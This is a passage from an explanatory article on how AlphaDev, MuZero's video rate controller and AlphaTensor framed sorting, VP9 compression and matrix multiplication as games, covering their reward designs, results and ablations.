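| 7 | 16 | 78 | 76 |
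| 8 | 19 | 92 | 91 |

The instruction missing from sort 3 is one of the copies into a spare register. After the first comparator, B ≤ C. The other two comparators then produce these three values:

first position: min(A, B, C)  
second position: max(min(A, C), B)  
third position: max(A, C)

Because B is no larger than C, min(A, B) equals min(A, B, C) and can replace it in the first position. Mankowitz and colleagues call this replacement the *swap move*.

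To see why it saves an instruction, follow the registers. The second comparator copies A into the spare register T before comparing A with C. Afterwards X holds min(A, C), and T still holds the old A. A standard third comparator would now copy X into T and compare X with B. AlphaDev's program omits the copy and compares the old A with B:

compare T with B  
if T was no larger, copy B into X  
if T was larger, copy B into T

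The smallest value ends up in T and the middle one in X. If A ≤ B, then A ≤ C, so min(A, C) is A, and T already holds the value the copy would have put there. If A > B, T may hold the wrong value, but the program then overwrites it with B.

For example, the first comparator changes the list 9, 7, 2 to 9, 2, 7. The second moves the 9 to the end and leaves 7 in X and the old 9 in T. The standard program would then replace that 9 with a 7 and compare the 7 with the 2. AlphaDev's program compares the 9 with the 2 instead and gets the same answer. It then puts the 2 in T, and the result is 2, 7, 9.

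Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compare this to move 37, a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake. The comparison is generous, since AlphaDev omitted only one copy, but it is easy to see how people had missed the shortcut. A programmer who thinks in comparators treats each one as a finished unit, and the shortcut is visible only between two of them. AlphaDev's game is played with individual instructions instead. In sort 8, AlphaDev found a similar saving, the *copy move*, which replaces max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)) at a point where D is certain to be at least min(A, C).

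Mankowitz and colleagues used a brute-force search to prove that 17 instructions is the minimum for sort 3 under these rules. The search space contained about 10^32 programs, and the search took more than three days even with shortcuts. It would be infeasible for four items.

### Lists of varying length

AlphaDev also wrote routines that accept any list up to a maximum length. VarSort4, for example, sorts up to four items. The benchmark version checks the list's length and then runs a separate sorting network for two, three or four items.

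If the list has two items, AlphaDev's version sorts them and returns. If it has more, the program immediately sorts the first three, which completes a list of three. For a list of four, it then runs a shortened sort 4, which only has to put the last item in its place among three that are already in order. Like the swap move, this saves work by using what earlier steps guarantee.

The table also includes VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers in Protocol Buffers (Google's format for storing and sending data), and a programming contest problem in the last row. Lower times are better.

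| Task | Human benchmark, time | AlphaDev, time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSort3 | 246,040 | 236,498 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 294,963 | 279,339 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 331,198 | 312,079 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 295,358 | 97,184 | 67% |
| Contest problem | 86,056 | 75,973 | 12% |

When the reward was for shorter programs instead, the three sorting routines shrank far more, from 33, 66 and 115 instructions to 21, 37 and 63. The versions in *AlphaDev*, Google DeepMind's public collection of the programs, have 25, 57 and 80, presumably because the team selected them for speed. In the contest problem, the faster program replaces slow multiplications with additions and subtractions, which makes it more than twice as long as the human one (29 instructions against 13), so a reward for shorter programs would not have favored it.

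### When passing the tests is a proof

Testing can prove that a sorting program is correct, provided that the program only copies items and compares them with each other. Normally, testing can reveal errors but can't prove that there are none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A routine for three 32-bit numbers, for example, has about 8 × 10^28.

Suppose such a program receives 5, 9, 2 and then 50, 90, 20. In both lists the second item is the largest and the third is the smallest, so every comparison sets the flag the same way, every conditional move does the same thing, and each item ends up in the same place. If the program sorts the first list correctly, it also sorts the second. Where the items end up depends only on their relative order in the input, and the number of possible orders is finite.

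Three items can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties. If all three differ, there are 6 orders. If two are equal, they can be smaller or larger than the third, which gives 6 more (three possible pairs, two cases each). In the last case, all three are equal. Ties matter because a faulty program might use conditional moves to copy one item if the flag indicates "less" and another if it indicates "greater". When the two items are equal, it copies neither, and the register keeps its old value.

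AlphaDev's scorer tests every ordering pattern, including those with ties. There are 13 patterns for three items, 75 for four and 541 for five. A program that passes all the tests for a given length correctly sorts every list of that length. For a routine that accepts several lengths, the same argument applies to each length separately, as long as the routine compares items only with each other.

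Sorting networks can be checked with an even smaller set of tests. According to the *zero-one principle*, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list, so 16 tests are enough for four items. The principle doesn't hold for all programs in AssemblyGame. In the supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It is two instructions shorter than the best known correct program, so it would have won the game if the scorer had used only those 16 tests.

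The number of patterns in the full test grows quickly, from 4,683 for six items to 545,835 for eight. The team therefore restricted the moves so that they could prove the zero-one principle held again. Roughly, the player may use a conditional move only if it would make no difference whenever the preceding comparison was a tie between two zeros or two ones. This reduced the tests for eight items to 256, though it may also have excluded some shorter programs.

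The argument no longer works once a program calculates with its inputs. VarInt stores a number in groups of seven bits, one group per byte, and uses each byte's eighth bit to indicate whether another byte follows. For example, 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program must remove the eighth bit from each byte and join the groups in reverse order, so the result depends on the input values. Five bytes have room for 35 bits of data, or about 34 billion combinations. Mankowitz and colleagues tested AlphaDev's programs on 80 inputs that cover common uses. The winning program is branchless and about three times as fast as the benchmark, partly because it uses a single addition to both check and clear the eighth bit. Passing the 80 tests is good evidence that the program works, but doesn't prove that it handles the remaining inputs correctly. People would have to study the code or test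 it much more widely before relying on it.

Hashing is even less like sorting, because it has no single correct output. A hash function turns a piece of data, such as a user name, into a number that a program uses to find the matching record. A good function is fast and rarely gives two different pieces of data the same number, so its quality is a matter of degree. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev made one hash function 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and that the new version became part of Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library, in 2023.

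### From the game to the C++ library

AlphaDev produced x86 instructions, but libc++ needed C++ code that compilers can translate for many kinds of processor. The team worked out what the programs were doing and wrote C++ versions by hand. For sort 5, they chose a 43-instruction program over the shorter 42-instruction one because the longer one led to more efficient C++.

Marco Gelmi, one of the paper's authors, submitted a patch to LLVM, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022), that builds the routines from two small functions. One is an ordinary comparator. The other contains the swap move and, according to the comment above it, requires the second and third items to be in order already. Sort 3 uses one of each. Sort 4 uses five ordinary comparators. Sort 5 uses three ordinary comparators and three swap moves. Each swap move saves one instruction,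 so sort 5 takes 43 instructions instead of the standard network's 46.

People turned AlphaDev's three separate lists of instructions into a reusable function with a stated precondition. This also made the routines available on ARM processors, whose instructions AlphaDev had never used. On any processor, the compiler now chooses the instructions, so the code that runs may not match AlphaDev's program line by line.

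During code review, some reviewers noticed that the early benchmarks for four items were poor. O'Dwyer (2022) was not worried, arguing that speed on "unrealistically small arrays" hardly matters if large ones get faster. O'Dwyer also asked for a test that the new code makes no unnecessary copies of the comparison function. Another reviewer asked why the routines were only for integers when floating-point numbers (numbers with fractions) seemed likely to benefit too. The final patch covers both and extends the existing test for copies. Klauser (2022) recorded its acceptance on 8 April 2022, fourteen months before the paper appeared in *Nature*.

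### Branchless code or the new trick?

DeepMind announced that the library was up to 70% faster for sequences of five items and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. "70% faster" means that the routine takes 70% less time. On an Intel Skylake processor, for example, the time for 32-bit integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds.

The library speedup doesn't measure the effect of AlphaDev's new instruction sequences alone, because the game and the library had different baselines. In the game, AlphaDev competed with branchless sorting networks and saved between zero and four instructions. In the library, its routines replaced older code full of branches. The old sort 3 routine compared two items and then jumped to different code depending on the result. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing that code early. With random data, they often predict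 wrong and must discard the work. A branchless routine avoids this even if it does more comparisons.

Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the branchless code and the swap move, without saying how much each contributed. Sort 4 gives a good idea of the swap move's share, because its C++ version doesn't use the move and AlphaDev's program for four items is no shorter than the known network. If the swap move were responsible for much of the gain, sort 4 should have improved much less than the other two. The ranges in this table cover three processors (Intel, AMD and ARM) and three types of number.

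| Routine | Swap moves in the C++ code | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 1 | 49–67% |
| Sort 4 | 0 | 57–75% |
| Sort 5 | 3 | 59–79% |

Sort 4 gained more than sort 3 and nearly as much as sort 5, so almost all of the improvement must come from removing the branches. The swap move saves one of the 18 instructions in sort 3, which would be about 6% if all instructions took the same time. A programmer who knew about sorting networks could have gotten most of the benefit by writing the standard ones in branchless C++, but nobody had done this in libc++, where the routines had gone unchanged for more than a decade.

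For long lists, the gains are small and uneven. At 262,144 items, the supplement's nine results range from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, and one is not statistically significant. The published figure of 1.7% is the result for 32-bit integers on ARM. Small gains are expected because a long sort spends most of its time splitting the list, and the new routines only help at the end. Vaish (2022), in *std::sort*, reports a much larger gain of up to 50% for numbers from a new splitting method that people designed.

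Benchmarks like these may also exaggerate the benefit in daily use, because they run a short piece of code repeatedly and its data is always quick to reach. Kutenin (2024) reports that branch-free splitting brought a 10–15% improvement when Google introduced it across its computers, much less than the benchmarks had suggested. DeepMind has given no comparable figure for AlphaDev's routines. Even so, a saving of 1% is worth having on something that computers do trillions of times a day, and it requires no extra work from the library's users.

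In August 2024, LLVM simplified the sorting code and merged the branchless and branching routines under common names. Kornienko (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, then reported that sorting small lists had become 5–25% slower, while sorting lists of more than 5,000 items had become 1.3 to 2 times as fast. LLVM withdrew the change in September, but Klauser (2024) restored it at the end of October because it also fixed an earlier slowdown on large inputs.

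A copy of LLVM's sorting code from May 2026 still contains AlphaDev's sequences of comparators and swap moves for three, four and five items. The library uses these routines to sort numbers in ascending or descending order. For text or a programmer-defined order, it still uses the old routines with branches.

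## How does MuZero turn video compression into a game?

The user of a video encoder sets a target bitrate, the average number of bits per second that the finished video may use, and the encoder tries to make the picture as good as it can within that limit. At a target of 512 kilobits per second, a five-second clip of 150 frames can use 2,560 kilobits, or about 17 per frame. If the encoder uses 20 kilobits on each of the first 75 frames, it has only about 14 left for each of the others. That is sensible if the clip opens with a football match and ends with a presenter at a desk, because fast motion takes more bits to encode, but it would be a mistake if the order were reversed.

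The encoder's *rate controller* divides up the bits. In libvpx, the open-source encoder for VP9, it picks a *quantization parameter* (QP) for each frame, a whole number from 0 to 255. Mandhane and colleagues replaced this controller with a trained player, MuZero Rate-Controller (MuZero-RC), and left the rest of the encoder unchanged.

### From a QP to a picture

To save space, an encoder predicts most frames from frames it has already encoded and stores only the difference between the prediction and the actual frame. It converts that difference into numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns, then rounds them to multiples of a step size set by the quantization parameter (QP). A value of 37 becomes 36 with a step of 4 and 40 with a step of 20. The larger step also turns every value below 10 into 0, which takes up hardly any space. Raising the QP therefore makes a frame less accurate but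 reduces the number of bits it uses.

The encoder predicts frames from other frames, so an error in one carries over into the next. Spending extra bits on a frame that many others depend on can improve all of them, and libvpx even creates reference frames that viewers never see, just to predict other frames from them. The right QP for a frame therefore depends on later frames. Mandhane and colleagues rule out classical methods such as mixed integer linear programming because no formula describes these effects.

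The work used a two-pass libvpx mode that is common for on-demand video. On the first pass, the encoder divides every frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and records how well it can predict them, how much they move and how noisy they are. On the second pass, it decides where to put the reference frames and then encodes the frames one at a time, using a QP from the controller for each.

### The constrained problem

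The task, as Mandhane and colleagues write it, is to choose the QPs that

maximise PSNR, subject to bitrate ≤ target

PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely the pixels of the encoded video match the original:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between original and encoded pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A typical error of about 8 gives a PSNR of 30 decibels (dB), and an error of about 2.5 gives 40 dB.

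The formula averages the errors before it takes the logarithm, so the worst parts of a video count most. If half of a clip has a PSNR of 40 dB and the other half 30 dB, the whole clip has a PSNR of 32.6 dB, much closer to that of the worse half. If the controller moves bits from the better half to the worse one until their PSNRs are 38 and 32 dB, the clip's PSNR rises to 34.0 dB. A player trained to maximize PSNR will therefore learn to move bits from easy frames to hard ones.

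One video is one episode, and each frame is one move. Before each move the player receives:

- the first-pass statistics for every frame of the video, including those still to come
- the QP, the PSNR and the number of bits for each frame encoded so far
- the position and type of the next frame (there are five types)
- the length of the video, the target bitrate and the share of the budget already spent

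The player receives statistics about the pictures instead of the pictures themselves. Engineers had designed these statistics years earlier for the ordinary controller. Later research has tried to do without such hand-designed summaries. *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026), which trains a controller for codecs that are neural networks, feeds the current and previous frames into a network that learns what to extract.

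Any list of QPs produces a playable VP9 file, so the only limit a player can break is the budget, whereas AlphaDev could also write a program that sorted incorrectly. The player chooses from 256 moves per frame, far fewer than in AlphaTensor's game, although a clip of 150 frames still allows about 10^361 different lists. Scoring is the difficult part, because the player has two conflicting aims and the search requires a single number.

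### Why one penalty weight does not suit every video

A common way to get a single number is to charge the player for using bits. In its simplest form, this method, called Lagrangian relaxation, gives the score

PSNR − λ · (bitrate − target)

where the weight λ sets how many decibels one kilobit per second is worth. The trouble is that the exchange rate differs from video to video. Take λ = 0.005 and two invented clips. In one of them, each extra kilobit per second adds 0.01 dB. The player gains 0.01, pays 0.005 and keeps spending, even after it has passed the target. In the other, each extra kilobit per second adds only 0.001 dB. There the player gains by saving bits, and it goes on saving when it is already far below the target and the picture is suffering. Each extra bit helps less as the bitrate rises, so in practice the player will stop somewhere, but it will stop at the target only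 by luck. To get both clips right, λ would need a separate value for each clip and each target.

Methods of this kind usually adjust λ during training, but the problem remains if one value has to serve thousands of videos. Mandhane and colleagues trained a version of MuZero in this way and tested it on the same clips as their own system. For equal PSNR, it needed 256% more bits than libvpx, or about three and a half times as many. It exceeded the target by more than 5% in 25.49% of cases and came within 5% of the target in only 0.68%. In the remaining 74% or so, it must have fallen more than 5% below the target. As with the invented clips, it used too many bits on some videos and too few on others.

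The comparison is not quite even. The team found this version hard to tune, needed several rounds of trial settings to get one stable run, and otherwise kept the settings of MuZero-RC. More tuning could probably have beaten 256%, but the need for so much tuning was one reason the team looked for another score.

### Competing against its own past

The solution was to score each encoding by whether it beats the player's earlier attempts at the same task. For each video and target bitrate, the training program keeps running averages of the PSNR and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. After each new encoding, the scorer compares the result with those averages. If the new result and the running average are both within the target bitrate, the higher PSNR wins. If either exceeds the target, the smaller overshoot wins, and anything below the target counts as zero overshoot. The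 player receives a return of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

As a formula, with P and O for the new PSNR and overshoot, and P̄ and Ō for the averages, this is

Return = sgn(P − P̄) · [O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0))

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if they don't. Here are three invented results for a clip with a target of 512 kilobits per second (kbps):

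| What happened | Past average | New encoding | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget, better picture | 36.0 dB at 500 kbps | 36.3 dB at 508 kbps | +1 |
| Better picture, but over budget | 36.0 dB at 500 kbps | 37.1 dB at 530 kbps | −1 |
| Over budget, but by less than before | 36.8 dB at 560 kbps | 36.1 dB at 530 kbps | +1 |

In the top row, nothing is over budget, so only the PSNR matters, and 36.3 beats 36.0. In the middle row, the new encoding is 18 kbps over budget, so the bracket is 0. The 1.1 dB improvement doesn't count, and the overshoot makes the return −1. In the bottom row, the picture got worse, but the player wins because the overshoot fell from 48 to 18 kbps. An encoding of 530 kbps can therefore win or lose depending on what the player did before. A player that regularly exceeds the budget can win by reducing its overshoot, but once it stays within the budget, it can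 win only by improving the picture.

In Mandhane and colleagues' pseudocode, each update to the averages gives the newest result a weight of 0.9 and the old average a weight of 0.1. After the win in the top row, the PSNR to beat would be 36.27 dB. The opponent is therefore roughly the player's last attempt, and it improves at the same pace as the player.

This scoring ignores the size of an improvement, so a gain of 0.01 dB earns as much as one of 3 dB, but it makes every video count equally. A static lecture might reach 45 dB while a crowd scene barely reaches 30, and with raw scores the network would have to learn these differences before it could tell good choices from bad ones. Comparing each game with a shared list of recent scores, as the box-packing program described earlier did, would not have worked well here for the same reason. Keeping a separate record for each video and target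 avoids this problem.

It also removes the search for λ. Mandhane and colleagues show that their return is the one Lagrangian relaxation would give, with λ fixed at 1, for a modified problem whose state includes the past averages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites this change as the reason the system needs no tuning for individual videos. λ can be the same for every video because both terms are now on the same scale, a win or a loss.

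This method requires repetition, because a record means little until the player has encoded the same video several times. The training set had 20,000 clips and five target bitrates, or 100,000 pairs. The players encoded 400 million frames during training. At about 150 frames per clip, that is roughly 27 attempts per pair. The team acknowledges that the method might not scale to very large collections and suggests that a network could learn to predict a fair baseline for a video it has not seen before.

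### Rewarding thrift

With the return above, a player that is within its budget has no reason to save bits. If it can't improve the picture, then 500 kbps and 480 kbps are worth the same. Mandhane and colleagues therefore trained a second version, Augmented MuZero-RC, which replaces the PSNR in the comparison with

PSNR − 0.005 · overshoot

Saving 20 kbps now counts as much as gaining 0.1 dB. The number 0.005 is roughly the average gain, in decibels, from each extra kilobit per second in the training videos. The score therefore includes a fixed exchange rate again, but the rate matters only when both encodings are within budget, because the comparison of overshoots now holds the player to the target. The team found that small changes to the number made no significant difference.

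### A learned model of the encoder

Like the original MuZero, MuZero-RC searches with a learned dynamics model. It condenses each state into 512 numbers, from which it predicts a probability for each of the 256 QPs and a value between −1 and 1. The value is the expected outcome of the contest with the player's past results. The network doesn't receive the averages of those results as input, so it has to estimate from the clip and its budget what result will be good enough to win.

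When the encoder has finished 39 frames of a clip, it needs a QP for frame 40. MuZero-RC simulates choosing a QP, such as 90, predicts the summary for frame 41, simulates choosing a QP for that frame, and so on, without encoding anything. It runs 200 of these simulations before choosing the QP for frame 40. That is too few to try all 256 possible QPs, so it uses the policy network to select promising ones.

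A single +1 or −1 at the end of 150 moves says very little about how an encoder behaves, and a dynamics model trained on that alone would have a hard time. The team gave the network four *auxiliary predictions* to make as well:

- the PSNR of the last frame encoded
- the number of bits that frame used (as a logarithm)
- the final PSNR of the whole video
- the final bitrate of the whole video

At every frame, the encoder supplies the correct answers for two auxiliary predictions, so the network gets frequent feedback on the effects of its choices. In training, errors in the policy have a weight of 1, errors in the value 0.5, and errors in each auxiliary prediction 0.1. Mandhane and colleagues describe the auxiliary predictions as crucial for learning the encoder's dynamics well enough to search with them. The original MuZero could represent a game in whatever way helped it predict rewards,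 values and moves, whereas here people who knew about video chose which quantities the network should track.

MuZero-RC learned rate control without demonstrations, whereas an earlier project from the same circle of researchers had trained a VP9 controller to imitate good solutions found by another program. AlphaTensor needed demonstrations because an untrained agent almost never clears a large cube. MuZero-RC could do without them partly because of how it was scored. An untrained rate controller always finishes the video, and against an opponent as weak as itself it wins often enough to learn.

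The training clips were three to seven seconds long, with 480 lines of pixels (480p). Training took 15 hours. The networks ran on six TPUs, and the encoding needed 3,000 CPU cores even though the program encoded each frame only once. Looking ahead with the real encoder could have taken up to 80 billion trial encodings.

### No search in the finished controller

The 3,062 test clips came from a public YouTube collection made for compression research. Mandhane and colleagues reduced the videos to 480p and cut them into five-second pieces. They encoded each piece at nine target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps, once with libvpx's own controller and once with each of the two versions of MuZero-RC.

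The trained controllers did no tree search in this test. For each frame, the controller ran its network once and used the QP with the highest probability, because choosing a QP should take little time compared with encoding the frame. The savings below therefore come from a network that learned during training which QPs the searches tended to select. The finished controller does not look ahead when it compresses a video, which matters for whether to call it a tool or an agent. Mandhane and colleagues do not report how much a search would have added.

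Like AlphaTensor, MuZero-RC predicts a spread of possible outcomes. Its search uses their average instead of favouring the best ones, which suits a controller that has to do well on every video.

### What the test measured

To compare two controllers, engineers plot the PSNR of each against the bitrate and measure the average gap between the two curves. The result, the *BD-rate*, is the percentage of bits one controller saves or wastes for the same quality. The team repeated the calculation with two other quality measures. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark instead of single pixels, and Netflix's VMAF estimates how good a video looks to viewers.

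| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in bits for equal PSNR | – | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Change in bits for equal SSIM | – | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Change in bits for equal VMAF | – | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Encodings over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Encodings more than 5% over | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Encodings within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

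The figures for the two trained versions are averages over five training runs. The savings varied little between runs, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.19 percentage points for PSNR.

Overshoots fell from 64% to 20% or 16%, but most of libvpx's overshoots were tiny. It went more than 5% over in only 6.13% of cases, and a small excess is acceptable in practice. The game's reward counts even one bit over the target as a defeat, so the player had good reason to avoid overshoots that libvpx's designers may not have minded. The fall of about two thirds in large overshoots is more useful. The augmented version comes within 5% of the target less often than the plain one, mainly because it more often stays well below the target, as its reward encourages.

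Mandhane and colleagues also looked at individual clips to see where the savings came from. In one, MuZero-RC slightly lowered the quality of the first 60 frames, which were easy, and used the bits on the harder ones that followed. In another, it used many bits on a reference frame, which improved every frame after it. A third clip had a scene change near the very end. libvpx's ordinary controller had nearly run out of bits by then and encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had been saving bits since the start. Both controllers had first-pass statistics covering the whole video, including the scene change, but libvpx made worse use of them.

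Some of MuZero's choices went against accepted practice. Chenjie Gu, a member of the team, gives an example in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022). Engineers usually give many bits to the first frame of a scene and again to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero often gave many bits to only one of the two, which was enough.

### Better pixels or a better picture?

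The savings are largest when quality is measured by PSNR, which the controller was trained on, and they shrink as the measure gets closer to what people see. The plain controller saves about nine times as much by PSNR as by VMAF (4.72% against 0.53%), and the augmented one saves more than three times as much. The rows of the table differ only in the quality measure, not in the controller or the videos.

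PSNR is a proxy for how good a video looks to viewers. A computer can calculate it quickly and exactly, and it usually rises when the picture improves. But it doesn't account for which errors viewers notice. An error in a patch of moving grass lowers PSNR as much as an equal error in a face, though a viewer would notice only the one in the face. A player trained on PSNR will fix whichever error takes fewer bits to correct.

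Gu told Kahn that MuZero handled complicated videos very well but struggled with slideshows. Viewers care about the slides, which stay on the screen for several seconds, and hardly notice the brief transitions between them. MuZero often used more bits on the transitions, where a lot changes from frame to frame, and fewer on the slides. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hard-coded rules for slideshows. Gu attributed the failure to MuZero's lack of information about how people experience video. Its inputs were statistics about blocks of pixels, and its score didn't measure what viewers look at, so more training on the same score would probably not have helped.

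Mandhane and colleagues mention an obvious remedy, which is to replace PSNR with VMAF in the reward and leave the rest of the game unchanged. They did not report trying it, so it's unclear how much of the gap would close. VMAF only estimates what viewers think, and an agent trained on it would presumably find videos that VMAF scores wrongly.

### On YouTube

DeepMind was working on video before the paper came out. In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* (December 2020), David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, spoke of "quite significant gains" from first experiments. By February 2022, the system was running on "a portion" of YouTube's live traffic and had reduced the bitrate by an average of 4% across a large and varied set of videos, according to DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022).

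The size of that portion is uncertain. Anton Zhernov, one of the paper's lead authors, told Kahn on the same day that the system was in active use on most but not all YouTube videos. DeepMind's *YouTube*, an undated page about the partnership, refers to "some of" the live traffic and gives the 4% as the saving at launch. The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since most is also a portion, and a share of videos is not the same as a share of traffic when a few videos get most of the views. But nobody involved seems to have published a number, and DeepMind chose the more modest wording for its own pages.

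The 4% is also hard to compare with the paper's results. YouTube's videos come in many lengths and resolutions, while the test used five-second clips at 480p. DeepMind says quality did not suffer but does not say how it measured quality. If the 4% is a saving at equal PSNR, the VMAF results suggest that the saving at equal perceived quality could be much smaller.

In June 2023, Google DeepMind announced that MuZero was now helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references for others, in addition to choosing QPs. The company said this had brought further savings but gave no figure. These decisions come before the QPs and affect everything after them, because a frame can only benefit from a good reference if the encoder has chosen to refer to it.

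The encoder's public source code lets an outside program take over the controller's work. Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, from libvpx 1.16.0, defines the interface. Besides the QP, the program may set the number of frames in a group, the type of each frame, the references it uses, and how the encoder weighs bits against errors in its own smaller choices. It may also return −1 instead of a QP to leave that decision to libvpx. The file does not mention MuZero, and any other controller could use the same interface. Alliance for Open Media's *Add APIs to allow external rate control* (2025) proposed nearly the same interface for the main open-source encoder of AV1, VP9's successor. The current version of that code is labelled experimental (Alliance for Open Media, 2025), and it doesn't show that a learned controller is using it.

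It is not publicly known whether MuZero still compresses videos for YouTube. The company appears to have made no dated statement about it after June 2023, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, still relies on the 2022 announcement. VP9 is also losing ground to AV1, in which 90% of YouTube's content was available by March 2026, according to OpenNET's *YouTube добавит поддержку AV2 в начале 2027 года, Intel готовит SVT-AV2* (2026). YouTube plans to introduce the next format, AV2, on its website in early 2027. McNeal (2026), in *YouTube streams may look better and buffer less*, puts AV2's expected advantage over AV1 at 25% to 32%, several times what MuZero saved by making better choices within VP9. A MuZero agent trained on VP9 can't simply move to the new format, because its model has learned how one encoder responds. Mandhane and colleagues expected their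 method to work for other codecs, but it would have to learn each one by playing again.

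## How much of the success comes from the formulation and how much from the learned search?

People wrote all three games, and neural networks learned to play them. The work was divided like this:

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Multiplication tensor | Program so far, registers and memory | First-pass statistics and encoding history |
| Legal moves | Subtract a rank-one term | Add one instruction | Choose one of 256 QPs |
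| Reward | −1 per move | Correctness, then length or speed | Win or loss against past results |
| Constraints | Preset list of coefficients | Six rules on instructions | Target bitrate |
| Worked examples | 5 million random tensors with solutions | None | None |
| Stopping rule | Zero tensor or 125 moves | Move limit | Last frame |
| Work after the game | Proof of a general method from a pattern | Translation into C++, code review | Tests on new clips, rules for slideshows |
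| Learned by the system | Which terms to subtract, how many moves remain | Which instruction comes next, how correct and fast the program will be | Which QP to choose, how the encoder will respond |

To judge how much the formulation and the learned search each contribute, we can hold one fixed, change the other, and see how much worse the results get. This is more useful than counting rows. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody credits them with AlphaZero's strength. Each of the three papers has an experiment of this kind, and since 2022 other researchers have worked on the same matrix problems without a learned player.

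### Removing parts of AlphaTensor

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and run it again. Fawzi and colleagues ran six ablations on the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, where the schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications.

| Component removed | Multiplications in the best algorithm found |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Quantile form of the value prediction | 52 |
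| Extra training on the best past games | 52 |
| Random reordering and sign changes | 53 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Self-play | 60 |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 64 |

Without the demonstrations, AlphaTensor did no better than the schoolbook rule. People wrote the program that generated the demonstrations and chose its mix of coefficients: 80% zeros, 9.9% each for 1 and −1, and 0.1% each for 2 and −2. The 49-multiplication algorithms AlphaTensor later found have between 73% and 81% zeros. Either the researchers correctly guessed the approximate share of zeros in good solutions, or the demonstrations biased AlphaTensor towards that share.

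But the demonstrations did little by themselves. A network trained only on them got to 60 when it guided the usual tree search. The six losses in the table (15, 11, 9, 4, 3 and 3) add up to 45, three times the difference between the schoolbook rule and AlphaTensor's result. The components evidently depend on one another, so giving each a percentage of the credit makes no sense.

The best evidence for learning comes from comparing players trained on different matrix sizes. In arithmetic modulo 2, a player trained on every size up to 5 found the 47-multiplication algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices, while a player trained only on 4 × 4 found nothing better than 49 multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues then gave a new player solutions for two smaller products, 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4, and it quickly found a 47-multiplication algorithm too. Solutions for only one of the two weren't enough.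 The researchers chose to train on many sizes, but they didn't build in what the small problems had in common with the large one.

All six ablations keep the network and the tree search, so they can't show whether a much simpler search would have done as well in the same game.

### AlphaDev's game without a network

Mankowitz and colleagues did make that comparison for sorting. They built AlphaDev-S, which plays with the same instructions, the same rules and the same correctness test as AlphaDev but has no neural network. It keeps one program and changes it at random, by adding an instruction, swapping two, or replacing all or part of one. It then calculates

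cost = errors in the output + α × length of the program

where α sets the weight of length against correctness. If the changed program has a lower cost than the best so far, AlphaDev-S will probably keep it. Otherwise it discards the change. The team tuned this method extensively and gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

They ran it from two starting points, an empty program and a correct program that was already close to the best:

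| Starting point | Sort 3, sort 4, sort 5 | VarSort3, VarSort4, VarSort5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty program | No correct program found | No correct program found |
| Good program | Same lengths as AlphaDev, in less time | Slower programs than AlphaDev's |

Random changes fail when the search starts from an empty program, because almost every short list of instructions sorts nothing and small improvements rarely lead to a working program. Mankowitz and colleagues mapped the programs each method had tried and found that AlphaDev-S stayed in a dense region around its starting point, while AlphaDev spread much further. They suggest that the value network guided AlphaDev out of the region of incorrect programs.

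Starting from a good program is reasonable, though, because the best sorting networks for three, four and five items were well known, and an engineer who wanted shorter code would naturally begin with them. AlphaDev-S did so and matched AlphaDev's 17 instructions for three items and 42 for five. These fixed-length routines led to the change in the C++ library. Searching among single instructions instead of whole comparators was apparently enough to find savings like the swap move, and people had made that choice when they designed the game.

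The results for lists of varying length favour AlphaDev over AlphaDev-S, but the two methods optimised different things. Timing a program after every change would have been far too slow for AlphaDev-S, so it minimised length, and the team timed its correct programs at the end. Length is a poor guide to speed in VarSort4 and VarSort5. AlphaDev could optimise running time directly because its network had learned to predict it. Some of its advantage therefore comes from having a better target, but learning made that target practical to use.

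For these routines, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs and AlphaDev-S up to 31 trillion, about 2.6 million times as many. These counts show how selective AlphaDev was, but they don't measure the computation used, since a random change takes far less computation than a tree search with a neural network. On sort 3 and sort 5, AlphaDev-S finished sooner than AlphaDev when given a good starting point, even though it still examined orders of magnitude more programs.

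The team's brute-force proof covers only sorting three items, so it doesn't rule out programs shorter than AlphaDev's 28 instructions for four items and 42 for five.

### A random walk to 47 multiplications

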